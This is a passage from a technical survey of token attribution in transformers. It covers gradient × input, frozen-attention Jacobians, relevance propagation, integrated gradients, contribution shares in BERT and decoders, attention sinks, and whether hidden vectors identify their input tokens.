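Normalisation at the output causes a different distortion. Before it, tokens 1 and 3 have shares of 22 and 78 per cent. If we divide $e_3 = (2.4, -0.4)$ by the root mean square of its coordinates, as Llama's normalisation does, their parts become $(-0.03, -0.19)$ and $(0.03, 0.19)$. These are equal and opposite, so each token now has a share of 50 per cent, even though normalisation only rescaled the vector.

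Attention breaks the sum as well. If a head has no biases, multiplying all incoming vectors by $t$ multiplies its scores by $t^2$ and its values by $t$. Differentiating gives

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial o_i}{\partial e_j}\, e_j = o_i + 2 \sum_j a_{ij} \left( s_{ij} - \bar s_i \right) v_j ,$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the average score under the attention weights. The extra term is twice the covariance between scores and values. Ali and colleagues derive its scalar counterpart and expect it to be nonzero in practice, because the scores depend on the same vectors as the values. Suppose a head gives weight 0.8 to a value of 1 and weight 0.2 to a value of 0. Its output is 0.8, but the parts add up to 1.24.

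### Freezing the weights and scales

Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and the normalisation's scaling factor as constants when computing derivatives. In PyTorch, this means calling `detach()` on each, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Attention and normalisation are then linear, so gradient × input conserves relevance through them. In the normalised example above, freezing the scale restores the shares of 22, 0 and 78 per cent.

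They compared the total relevance with the output score in a sentiment model and a digit classifier. The totals from ordinary gradient × input matched the score poorly, and in the digit classifier they were almost anticorrelated with it. The totals from the repaired version followed the score closely, with small gaps that they attribute to biases.

They also tested whether the repair ranks tokens better. They replaced every token in a sentence with an "unknown" marker, then restored the tokens from most to least relevant and recorded how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On the SST-2 sentiment data, the area under this curve was 0.847 for gradient × input and 0.908 with both repairs, compared with 0.664 for a random order.

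Freezing the normalisation scale accounts for nearly all of this gain. On its own, it reached 0.907 on SST-2 and improved the result on all nine datasets. Freezing only the attention weights reached 0.855 on SST-2 and made the result slightly worse on two of the nine. These results strongly support freezing the scale, but the reason to freeze attention as well is mainly to get an exact sum. The experiment tested class scores, though, and a method that ranks tokens well for a class may not give accurate shares for a hidden vector.

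Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies the same idea to a vector. He freezes the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the nonlinear factor in each activation function, then computes the Jacobian of the model's final hidden vector with respect to each input embedding, which he calls the detached Jacobian, $J_i^+$. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the sum $\sum_i J_i^+ x_i$ reproduced the final vector in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$. The ordinary Jacobian did not. Each detached Jacobian is valid only at the input where it was computed, so it can't predict what happens if a token changes.

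The exact sum does not determine how to divide a product, which is also true of the decomposition of Hong and colleagues. Llama's feed-forward block multiplies two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that both depend on the input. If $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, freezing $a$ assigns all 6 units of the product to the inputs of $b$, freezing $b$ assigns them all to the inputs of $a$, and an even split assigns 3 to each. Golden freezes the factor that has passed through the activation function, which is a reasonable convention.

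### Relevance propagation and the attention weights

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes these choices explicit. It starts with an output score and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a linear layer with outputs $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji} x_i + b_j$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \epsilon}\, R_j ,$$

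where $\epsilon$ is a small stabilising number. The biases absorb some relevance, which belongs to no token. For activation functions, LRP usually passes the relevance back unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early transformer implementations left this step out and so did not propagate relevance through the feed-forward blocks.

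Researchers still disagree about whether to freeze attention weights when computing gradients. Freezing them ignores a token's effect on where a head attends. A word such as "not" could redirect a head from one token to another while adding almost nothing to the head's output, and the word's share would then be close to zero. This is a serious omission if the purpose is to measure everything a hidden vector depends on.

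Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore send relevance back through the softmax too. If $s_k$ are the scores going in and $a_k$ the weights coming out, their rule is

$$R(s_k) = s_k \Big( R(a_k) - a_k \sum_m R(a_m) \Big) .$$

They argue that the softmax has a built-in bias, because $N$ scores of zero still produce weights of $1/N$, so part of the relevance should go to that bias rather than to any token. They count this share toward the total, so relevance is still preserved, though the token scores alone no longer sum to the output. In their preliminary experiments, most rules that forced a strict sum through the softmax were numerically unstable.

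A weakness of their rule is that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged, but it changes the individual $R(s_k)$, because the rule multiplies each one by its score.

Both approaches appear in later methods. DAVE (2026) holds the attention weights fixed, as Ali and colleagues do, according to *Playing the network backward* (2026). *HiLRP* (2026) breaks attention in vision transformers into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products, normalisation or gating, and aggregation. Each has a rule that conserves relevance, so any attention design built from them conserves it too. The rule for products treats one factor as a fixed gate, which is arbitrary in the same way as the example with $a$ and $b$.

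*Revisiting LRP* (2025) shows that, in models that add position vectors to the input, leaving out the relevance of those vectors violates conservation. For BERT, $J_i^+$ should therefore be multiplied by the full input embedding, including the position and segment vectors. With the weights and scales frozen, one can multiply $J_i^+$ by the word, position and segment vectors separately to see how much of a token's contribution comes from the word itself.

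### Integrating along a path from a baseline

Another way to get an exact sum is to keep every derivative and average them over many inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced this method, called integrated gradients, for scalar outputs. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The baseline must represent the absence of information, as a black image or a zero embedding does.

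For a hidden vector, the average is an integrated Jacobian:

$$\bar J_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

By the chain rule, the rate at which $e$ changes along the line is $\sum_i J_i (x_i - x_i')$. Integrating this from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change, so

$$\sum_i \bar J_i (x_i - x_i') = e(x) - e(x') .$$

This property is called completeness. It holds for every coordinate of the vector without freezing any factors, so the score includes the effects of tokens on attention weights. The method also helps with saturation, because the path can pass through a region where the derivative is still large.

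However, the parts depend on the baseline, because they explain the difference between the hidden vector for the input and the one for the baseline. In the three-token example, a zero baseline gives shares of 22, 0 and 78 per cent. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$ at every position, the parts are $(0, 0)$, $(-0.6, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the shares are 0, 46 and 54 per cent. Token 1's share is now zero because its input vector equals the baseline vector.

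*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) notes that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and gives sets of axioms under which it is. Such results support the formula for a given baseline, but they don't determine which baseline to use. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) calls the choice of baseline an open research question.

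A zero baseline is particularly awkward for BERT. If it sets the whole input embedding to zero, including the position vector, every point on the line is a multiple of $x$. The first normalisation turns all but the points closest to zero into almost the same vector. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$, half of the change happens before $\alpha = 6 \times 10^{-7}$. A sum over a few hundred evenly spaced points will miss this change and return parts close to zero. These parts won't add up to $e(x) - e(x')$, so comparing their sum with this difference would catch the error. Keeping the position vectors in the baseline, or using padding tokens, avoids such paths.

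Integration also takes more computation, since it repeats the derivative at every step. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* reports that the method's inventors found 20 to 300 steps enough to keep the error within 5 per cent. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that integration takes one to two orders of magnitude more computation than a single gradient, and shows that networks homogeneous of degree 1 can avoid this overhead. With a zero baseline, the gradient of such a network is constant along the line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients equal gradient × input. Transformers can't use this shortcut because their normalisation and softmax are not homogeneous of degree 1.

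*LIG* (2026) integrates within one transformer layer at a time. It reduces each output to a scalar and divides the contributions by the total change, so they sum to 1 without norms. These signed shares can be negative or greater than 1, and they become unstable when the total change is close to zero.

### Integrated Jacobians in sentence encoders

The most developed use of integrated Jacobians is in sentence encoders, which turn two texts $a$ and $b$ into vectors and compare them. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, wanted to know which pairs of tokens produce a high similarity. If the similarity is the dot product of the two vectors, and each vector is a sum of token parts, the contribution of a pair is the dot product of its two parts:

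$$A_{ij} = \big[\bar J_{a,i}\,(a_i - r_i)\big] \cdot \big[\bar J_{b,j}\,(b_j - r_j)\big] .$$

Here $r$ is a baseline of padding tokens. The $A_{ij}$ add up to the similarity only if the encoder maps the baseline to the zero vector. Subtracting the baseline's vector from every embedding met this condition, but required fine-tuning the model and replacing cosine similarity with a dot product. The best adjusted model had a correlation of 85.9 with human similarity ratings, against 87.6 for its unadjusted counterpart.

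The number of steps needed depended heavily on the layer and the model, so a step count taken from another paper may be too low. In an MPNet encoder, 50 steps gave an error of about 0.005 for attributions to the vectors at layer 9. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps for an error of 0.002, and for earlier layers the error had not begun to converge at 2,500 steps. In an equally deep RoBERTa model, attributions all the way to the input had an error of about 0.01 with 2,500 steps.

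Many of their token-pair attributions stop at an intermediate layer, which takes less compute. But the vectors at that layer already mix information from multiple input tokens, so these scores describe pairs of positions and not necessarily pairs of input tokens.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, brought back cosine similarity and reduced the loss from the adjustment to 0.3 points. They also tried the method on models without the adjustment, where the two baselines have a similarity of about 1, so the attributions add up to roughly the pair's similarity plus 1. For a pair with a similarity of 0.8, more than half of the total comes from the baselines, and there is no way to tell how that share is spread over the token pairs.

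They compared these approximate attributions with exact ones from an adjusted model trained the same way. For pairs with a similarity above 0.75, the rank correlation at layer 11 was 0.81. For pairs above 0.5, it was 0.60 at layer 10 and 0.40 at layer 9. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two models. Still, a 2025 survey, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, overstates the agreement by calling the correlation sufficient without mentioning the layer.

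### Projecting on one direction

When only one property of a hidden vector matters, such as its support for a particular next word or its score on a linear classifier that detects plural nouns, it is enough to compute $u^\top J_i$, where $u$ is the direction that represents the property. Liu and colleagues use this approach, which takes a single backward pass.

The choice of direction can change the ranking. In the three-token example, take $u = (0, 1)$, which selects the second coordinate of $e_3$. The gradient norms give token 3 the largest share, at 59 per cent. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives parts of −0.4, 0 and 0, so the coordinate's entire value of −0.4 comes from token 1. Token 3's own two coordinates each strongly influence this coordinate, but at their present values the two effects cancel.

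Projection suits questions about a known property, but not questions about mixing in general. It also gives no information along some directions. For example, root-mean-square normalisation with a uniform learned scale fixes the hidden vector's length, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero for every token, much as the summed gradient is after layer normalisation.

Combining a projection with frozen weights and scales is often a good compromise. It needs only one backward pass and gives signed parts that add up to $u \cdot e$, apart from biases.

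The compute requirements below are for a sentence of $n$ tokens in BERT-base. Forward-mode passes cover every position and layer, while backward passes cover one contextual embedding.

| Variant | Question it answers | Do the parts add up? | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm (HTA) | How far would the vector move if the token's embedding changed slightly? | No | 768 backward passes, or about 50 for an estimate | Misses saturated inputs; depends on the norm |
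| HTA × input | How sensitive is the vector to the coordinates that are large in this token? | No | Same as HTA | Depends on the choice of axes |
| Jacobian times input, $J_i x_i$ | How would the vector change if the token's embedding shrank slightly towards zero? | Only for functions of degree 1 | $n$ forward-mode passes | Vanishes at layer normalisation |
| The same with frozen weights and scales | Which part of the vector comes from the token, given the attention weights? | Yes, apart from biases | $n$ forward-mode passes | Ignores effects on attention; the split of products is a convention |
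| Integrated Jacobian | Which part of the change from a baseline comes from the token? | Yes, with enough steps | $n$ forward-mode passes per step | Depends on the baseline; can need thousands of steps |
| Projection on a direction $u$ | How strongly does the token affect one property of the vector? | Only when combined with an additive variant | 1 backward pass | Misses all other directions |

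## What the shares show in BERT and in later models

The original measurement of contribution shares covers only one model. Brunner and colleagues ran the pretrained, uncased BERT-base on the 408 development examples of the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus. Each example is a pair of sentences that may or may not mean the same thing, and the pairs are 26 to 92 tokens long. The paper reports an average length of 58 tokens, but its total of 21,723 tokens comes to 53 per example.

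### Self-shares by layer

| After layer | Median self-share | Positions where another token has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The self-share falls at every layer. Brunner and colleagues say strong mixing starts at layer 3, because up to that point each position's own token contributes the most to its embedding. Measured by self-share, however, most of the mixing happens in the first layer. The self-share starts at 100 per cent and falls 89 points by layer 12, and 69 of those points are lost in the first layer.

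A token can have a small share and still be the largest contributor when the rest is divided among many tokens. With 58 tokens, the other 57 together contribute 89.3 per cent at layer 12, an average of 1.6 per cent each. The position's own token therefore contributes about seven times as much as an average other token, down from 25 times after layer 1.

### Near and distant context

Brunner and colleagues also grouped the other tokens by their distance from the position. The closest neighbours contribute the most in the first, middle and last layers. Tokens eleven or more places away contribute more in the deeper layers than in the early ones.

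Both results are easy to overinterpret. In the comparison across layers, each distance group is scaled separately so that its values over the twelve layers add up to 1. The scaled values show in which layer a group contributes most, but not whether distant tokens ever contribute more than near ones. Locality here means that each near token contributes more than each distant token. A position in the middle of a 58-token input has 20 tokens within ten places and 37 further away, so the distant tokens could still contribute more in total.

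The sources of context change with depth in one example sentence, which says that a "foodservice pie business" doesn't fit a company's "long-term growth strategy". In the early layers, the vector for "fit" draws mainly on its neighbours. Towards the last layers, it draws on its object, "strategy", and on the second "fit" in the paraphrase that follows. The vector for "long" draws on "term" but draws little on the hyphen between them.

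The second "fit" points to a problem with the corpus. In a pair of near-identical sentences, many words have a distant twin, which may account for part of the late rise in distant contributions. The authors repeated the analysis on two other datasets, which only partly settles this:

- CoLA has 1,043 single sentences, with an average of 11 tokens. The same general trend appears, but few of its tokens have any neighbour more than ten places away.
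- MNLI again consists of sentence pairs. The first 4,000 examples, with 155,964 tokens and an average length of 39, gave very similar results to the original corpus.

Self-shares were slightly higher on CoLA, and another token was also slightly more often the largest contributor. The paper attributes both differences to CoLA's shorter sentences. This explanation is less convincing for the second, since a shorter sentence has fewer tokens that could contribute more than the position's own. All three datasets went through the same trained model, so the results hold for different texts but may not hold for other encoders.

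### Is locality learned?

Brunner and colleagues conclude that the preference for neighbours must be learned, because attention can reach every position equally easily. They report no control with an untrained model, but the inference is sound for BERT. An untrained BERT has random, independent position vectors, so the vector for position 8 is no more similar to that for position 9 than to that for position 40. Averaged over many random initialisations, near and distant tokens would therefore have equal shares, apart from effects of repeated words.

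A control would still help in judging the size of the effect. The totals at each distance appear to be sums over all tokens, and a 58-token input has 57 pairs of tokens one place apart but only 29 pairs that are 29 places apart. The totals would therefore roughly halve over that range even if every pair contributed equally. Running the same code on a randomly initialised BERT would show how much of the measured slope comes from having fewer distant pairs.

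The control matters more for the amount of mixing. As the lazy-walk example showed, self-shares can fall with depth even in an untrained network, so the decline from 30.6 to 10.7 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline.

A rough calculation gives one for the first layer. BERT starts training with random weights whose standard deviation is about 0.02, which makes attention nearly uniform. The product of the value and output matrices then has a Frobenius norm of about 8.5, which attention divides among the 58 tokens. The residual connection contributes an identity matrix with a norm of 27.7 to the position's own Jacobian. The untrained self-share after layer 1 is therefore about

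$$\frac{27.7}{27.7 + \tfrac{57}{58} \times 8.5} \approx 77\%,$$

or somewhat over half with spectral norms. The trained model's 30.6 per cent is well below both, so BERT probably learned most of its first-layer mixing as well as its locality.

### [CLS] and classes of word

The [CLS] marker, which starts every BERT input and whose final vector is used for classification, is an exception to locality. In the paraphrase corpus, it draws mainly on tokens around position 30, near the [SEP] marker that ends the first sentence. The tokens directly before and after that [SEP] contribute the most, and the second sentence seems to contribute more than the first.

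Brunner and colleagues suggest that this comes from next-sentence prediction, a pretraining task in which BERT uses the [CLS] vector to predict whether the second sentence follows the first. This explanation is plausible but untested. RoBERTa, which was trained without this task, would be a natural comparison.

Word classes differ little after layer 1, when almost all have a median self-share below 35 per cent, though [CLS] keeps more than 40 per cent. From layer 4 to layer 12, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep more of their own input than determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and possessives. This may be because a word such as "the" has little meaning of its own to preserve, so its position can hold more context. Part of the gap could also come from the normalisation of the input embeddings, which scales each token's Jacobian by a different factor if the derivative is taken with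 respect to the embeddings before normalisation.

### Why a causal mask favours early tokens

The argument that locality must be learned does not apply to causal decoders, because their mask treats positions differently before any training. Information in a decoder can stay at its position or move to a later one, but it cannot move to an earlier one. In a decoder with five tokens and three layers, token 5 has only one route to the last position, which is to stay there in every layer. Token 4 has 3 routes, token 3 has 6, token 2 has 10 and token 1 has 15. In general, token $i$ of $n$ has $\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}$ routes through $L$ layers.

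Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, turned this count into a bound on the Jacobian. Over-squashing is a term from graph networks, where *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes it as the loss or distortion that results when a node compresses information from a rapidly growing neighbourhood into a vector of fixed size. In simplified notation, the bound for the final vector $y_n$ is

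$$\left\| \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i} \right\| \le C \sum_{\text{routes } i \to n} \; \prod_{\text{steps } k \to m} \left( \frac{a_{mk}}{\beta} + \delta_{mk} \right),$$

where $a_{mk}$ is the attention weight from position $m$ to position $k$, $\beta$ stands for the effect of normalisation, and $\delta_{mk}$ represents the residual connection, which is 1 if $k = m$ and 0 otherwise. Early tokens have more terms in the sum.

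The number of routes is not the same as their total weight, though, and a high upper bound doesn't mean that the derivative itself is large. The bound also treats the attention weights as independent of the input. Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, show what this leaves out. Besides the effect through the key, covered earlier, the Jacobian of a position with respect to itself contains an effect through the query:

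$$W_{VO}\, \Sigma\, W_{QK}^{\top} .$$

Here $W_{VO}$ combines the value and output matrices, $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, and $\Sigma$ is the attention-weighted covariance of the vectors the position attends to. If those vectors are all identical, the term is zero, because redirecting attention among them changes nothing. If they differ enough, a small change that would shrink under fixed attention weights can grow. The bound therefore applies to a simplified network and may not hold for a real one.

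Barbero and colleagues tested the broader idea of lost information by comparing vectors and outputs, without computing shares. In Gemma 7B, a Google model, they compared the final vectors for two strings of ones, one of them a digit longer than the other. At around 50 digits, the difference between the vectors was close to the limit of the model's numerical precision. They also asked Gemini 1.5 to copy one digit from a string of ones containing a single zero. By 300 digits, it made mistakes when the zero came last, but the task was considerably easier when the zero came first. This is consistent with an advantage for early tokens, though strings of repeated digits are an extreme case.

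### The residual connection and the U shape

Routes through attention alone would leave the last token with very little influence on its own position. The residual connection prevents this. In a decoder version of "The bank flooded", let each position average equally over the words it can see, and give the residual connection and attention equal weight. The shares for position 3 are then:

| Layers | Attention only: "The" / "bank" / "flooded" | With residual connection |
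|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 17% / 17% / 67% |
| 2 | 61% / 28% / 11% | 32% / 24% / 44% |
| 3 | 79% / 18% / 4% | 45% / 25% / 30% |

With the residual connection, the middle word has the smallest share after two and three layers. This U shape resembles a well-known weakness of language models, which often use information at the start and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle.

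Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, solves the same averaging model for long texts and many layers. If $x$ is a token's position as a fraction of the text, attention alone gives the last position a density of influence

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!} \left( \ln \frac{1}{x} \right)^{H-1}$$

after $H$ layers. For $H = 1$ this is flat, and for larger $H$ it grows without limit towards the start of the text. The residual connection adds a spike at the last token, along with routes that use attention in some layers and skip it in others.

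Chowdhury then measured Jacobian norms in Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer decoder, with random weights and 2,048 tokens. The BERT study lacks this kind of random-weight control. The measured curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory. Removing the model's rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions, left the curve almost unchanged.

In the pretrained version of the same model, the norms averaged over 200 texts kept the overall U shape. The ratio of the highest norm to the lowest rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 after. These are norms rather than shares, but dividing them all by a common total wouldn't change the ratios.

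Training also added features that the theory lacks. In texts made by joining 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model's norms had sharp spikes at the joins, while the untrained model's did not. The peak at the end also widened, from the last token alone to the last 10 to 15 per cent of the text. The wider peak helps to resolve a disagreement about why recent tokens have so much influence, which Barbero and colleagues attributed to training and Chowdhury attributes to the residual connection. The residual connection explains the last token's influence on its own position, but the tokens just before it seem to gain theirs through training.

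Chowdhury's claim that influence in the middle of the text shrinks like $1/(H-1)!$ is too strong. The formula above shrinks at that rate, but influence through routes that skip attention in most layers does not. With 24 layers and equal weight on attention and the residual connection, his full formula gives a density of about $10^{-4}$ halfway through the text, compared with $1/23! \approx 4 \times 10^{-23}$. The hundredfold ratio he measured in the untrained model is also far smaller than factorial decay would produce.

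### Shares in pretrained decoders

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) computed normalised shares for ten pretrained decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters, including models from the BLOOM, Falcon and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens, they computed the length of the gradient of the most likely next token's probability with respect to each input embedding. They averaged these lengths over the texts and divided by the total over positions. The resulting profiles are broad and often U-shaped.

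These shares can't be compared directly with BERT's because they describe a single output probability instead of the whole hidden vector, and only at the last position. The averaging also gives hardly any weight to texts where the model is almost certain of the next token, because the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1. Normalising each text before averaging would avoid this.

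To explain the profiles, Herasimchyk and colleagues used attention rollout, which multiplies token-to-token matrices layer by layer. They measured the distance between predicted and actual profiles on a scale where 1 means moving all the influence from one end of the text to the other. Attention alone put nearly all the influence on the first token, and its average error over 30 combinations of model and dataset was 0.62. Giving attention and the residual connection equal weight in every layer reduced the error only to 0.60. Estimating the weight of attention in each layer from the sizes of the vectors entering and leaving the attention block reduced it to 0.09.

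This is good evidence that the balance between attention and the residual connection shapes position profiles in real decoders. It can't show which part of the profile exists before training, because the estimated weights come from trained models. Chowdhury raises this objection and avoids the problem with an untrained control, though his main comparison uses only one small model.

Some position encodings favour recent tokens by design. ALiBi, which the BLOOM and Falcon models in the study use, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. A decoder with ALiBi therefore has some locality before training, so locality alone does not show that the model learned it.

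### How attention to the first token limits mixing

Trained decoders often direct much of their attention to the first token, usually a beginning-of-text marker. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the marker receives almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. They argue that attending to the first token keeps deep models from mixing tokens too much.

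This could work because, in the derivative of an attention head with respect to another position $j$, every term is multiplied by the attention weight $a_{ij}$. If 80 per cent of the weight goes to the marker, only 20 per cent is left for all the other tokens. The marker's vector adds no information about the text, because no later token can mix into it. In one Gemma 7B head, the marker also had the smallest value vector, so attending to it added little to the output.

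The paper uses the Jacobian norm as its measure of mixing, but it only bounds the norm and doesn't compute it or any shares. Its experiment changes a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracks how far the change spreads through the vectors at other positions. The change spread much further without the beginning marker. This fits the paper's argument, but removing a marker that the model normally relies on may also disrupt it in other ways. The bound also predicts that larger models and models trained on longer texts need stronger attention sinks. Tests on the Llama 3.1 family and on models trained for the paper confirmed this, which supports the argument more strongly than the word-change experiment.

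Chowdhury suggests that the extra routes from early tokens are the true origin of attention sinks. His untrained model doesn't support this, since its attention is nearly uniform and no head has a sink. The routes explain the first token's influence through many layers, but not why a trained head would put most of its attention on that token.

Attention sinks also complicate shares in decoders. A large share for the beginning marker means that the hidden vector would change if the marker's embedding changed, but that embedding stays fixed in normal use. Shares are therefore worth reporting both with and without the marker, because readers could otherwise mistake a high share at position 1 for evidence that the model relies heavily on the opening of the text.

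### State-space and hybrid models

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a fixed-size state that they update at each token. Information from an early token has to persist through every update to reach the end of the sequence. HTA needs only derivatives, so it would work on these models too, but published shares for them are hard to find.

The closest evidence is indirect. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2026) compared how varied the token vectors are within each layer of 21 pretrained models. It used the effective rank, which is high when the vectors spread over many directions and low when they lie along a few. Heavy mixing can make vectors more alike, but so can other processes, and the effective rank does not show which tokens contributed to which vector.

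Transformers kept 87 per cent of their peak variety at the output, compared with 55 per cent for state-space models and 56 per cent for hybrids. Hoang and colleagues then replaced many of the trained weights with random ones, and the order reversed. The average effective rank at the output, as a fraction of its maximum, fell from 0.42 to between 0.07 and 0.23 in transformers, depending on the type of random weights. In state-space models it rose from 0.27 to between 0.65 and 0.71. The loss of variety in trained state-space models therefore isn't a necessary result of their architecture, although comparing only trained models could easily have suggested that it was.

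## What a share does and does not mean

A token's self-share does not measure how much of the word its vector keeps. BERT's median self-share after its last layer is 10.7 per cent, but in an experiment in the same paper, Brunner and colleagues could identify the input token from 93 per cent of the last-layer vectors.

### Recovering the token from its vector

The experiment tests token identifiability, meaning that some function maps a contextual embedding back to the input token at its position. Brunner and colleagues ran BERT on the paraphrase corpus and paired every hidden vector with the input embedding at the same position. For each layer, they trained a map to predict the input embedding from the hidden vector. The simplest map was a single matrix without a bias. To test a map, they found the input embedding in the same text closest to the prediction and checked whether it was the one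 paired with the hidden vector.

The evaluation used ten-fold cross-validation, with 70 per cent of the data for training, 15 per cent for deciding when to stop training and 15 per cent for testing. All tokens from one example went into the same part, so the map was always tested on new examples. Random guessing would be right 1.7 per cent of the time, because an average text has 58 candidates.

The 93 per cent comes from the linear map with cosine distance. A small neural network trained on $L_2$ distance recovered only 82 per cent from layer 11. A better map might recover more, so a recovery rate is a lower bound.

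The encoding of a token's identity also changes with depth. The map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70 per cent of tokens from layers 11 and 12, while the map trained on layer 12 worked even better on earlier layers.

One weakness of the test is that BERT's input embeddings include position vectors, so a map could pick the right candidate from its position alone. Brunner and colleagues reply that, according to earlier research, BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3. Their experiment with neighbouring tokens is better evidence, because recovery rates were much lower for neighbours than for the tokens themselves. If a map could identify position 8, it could also learn to output the vector for position 9, so neighbours should be almost as easy to recover.

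Position must still play some part, because many words occur in both sentences of a paraphrase pair, and the input embeddings of the two occurrences differ only in position and segment. Searching the whole vocabulary for the word embedding alone would be a cleaner test of whether the word's identity is preserved.

### Why a small share is enough

Choosing one of 58 candidates takes about 6 bits, and a BERT vector has 768 numbers in which to store them. The token only has to stand out from the other candidates. As a simple model, treat the shares as coefficients and the input embeddings as perpendicular vectors of length 1:

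$$h = 0.107\, x_{\text{own}} + 0.0157 \sum_{k=1}^{57} x_k .$$

The cosine with $h$ is 0.67 for the position's own token and 0.10 for every other token, so a nearest-neighbour lookup would find the right token without any training.

A trained map can recover a token from a hidden vector even when another token has a larger share. If the vector is $(0.1a,\ 5b)$, token $a$ has a share of 2 per cent, but a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and drops the second recovers $a$ exactly. This seems to be common in BERT. In the last layer, another token has the largest share at 30 per cent of positions, but the lookup fails at only 7 per cent. So at least 23 per cent of positions have another token with a larger share, yet the lookup still finds the right one.

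*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) adds a partial explanation, citing other researchers' measurements, which suggest that attention changes BERT's vectors little compared with the residual connection.

Unlike shares, recovery rates can also add up to more than 100 per cent, because one vector could identify tokens 7, 8 and 9 at the same time.

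### Vectors that identify the whole prompt

A newer result makes it even harder to treat a share as a quantity of information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely have different final vectors. A function with this property is called injective. The proof assumes that:

- the model is a causal decoder with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length;
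- every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point (the GELU activation function qualifies, but rectified linear units do not);
- the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution;
- training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector, and the paper shows that this remains true under gradient descent.

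A search for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, also found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

One algorithm uses the causal mask to recover prompts one token at a time. The vector at position 1 depends only on token 1, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps that token and moves on to position 2. The algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly.

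This experiment shows less than the theorem proves, because the algorithm needs the vectors at every position. It shows that a vector identifies its own token once the earlier tokens are known. Exact recovery from the final vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the vectors at all positions. It assumes the theorem's conditions hold for GPT-2, so each set of vectors has one correct text and the difficulty is computing it.

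The theorem guarantees that two vectors differ, but not by how much. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) shows that a set of vectors stays distinct under any error smaller than half the smallest distance between them. He then rounded the hidden vectors of several models and found no collisions at 8 bits, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This is consistent with Nikolaou and colleagues finding no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, because rounding the weights gives a slightly different network, whereas rounding the hidden vectors merges nearby vectors directly.

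Von Strauss also reports that the final vector moves less per changed token in longer texts, but this is probably mostly an effect of his measure. He takes random pairs of texts and divides the distance between their vectors by the number of positions where the texts differ. Unrelated texts differ almost everywhere, so the divisor grows with text length, while the distance can't exceed about twice the vectors' norm.

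### Does injectivity make every share 100 per cent?

The theorem does not cover BERT, which isn't causal. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assumed that every BERT vector is unique. They argued that sentences are countable while the space of vectors is not, so two vectors are extremely unlikely to coincide. This is plausible but not a proof, since BERT's vectors aren't random.

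If the assumption holds, each vector determines its whole sentence. Let $X_i$ be the token at position $i$ and $H(X_i)$ its entropy, a measure of how uncertain we are about the token before seeing the vector. Seeing $e_j^l$ removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is

$$I(X_i;\, e_j^l) = H(X_i) \quad \text{for every } i .$$

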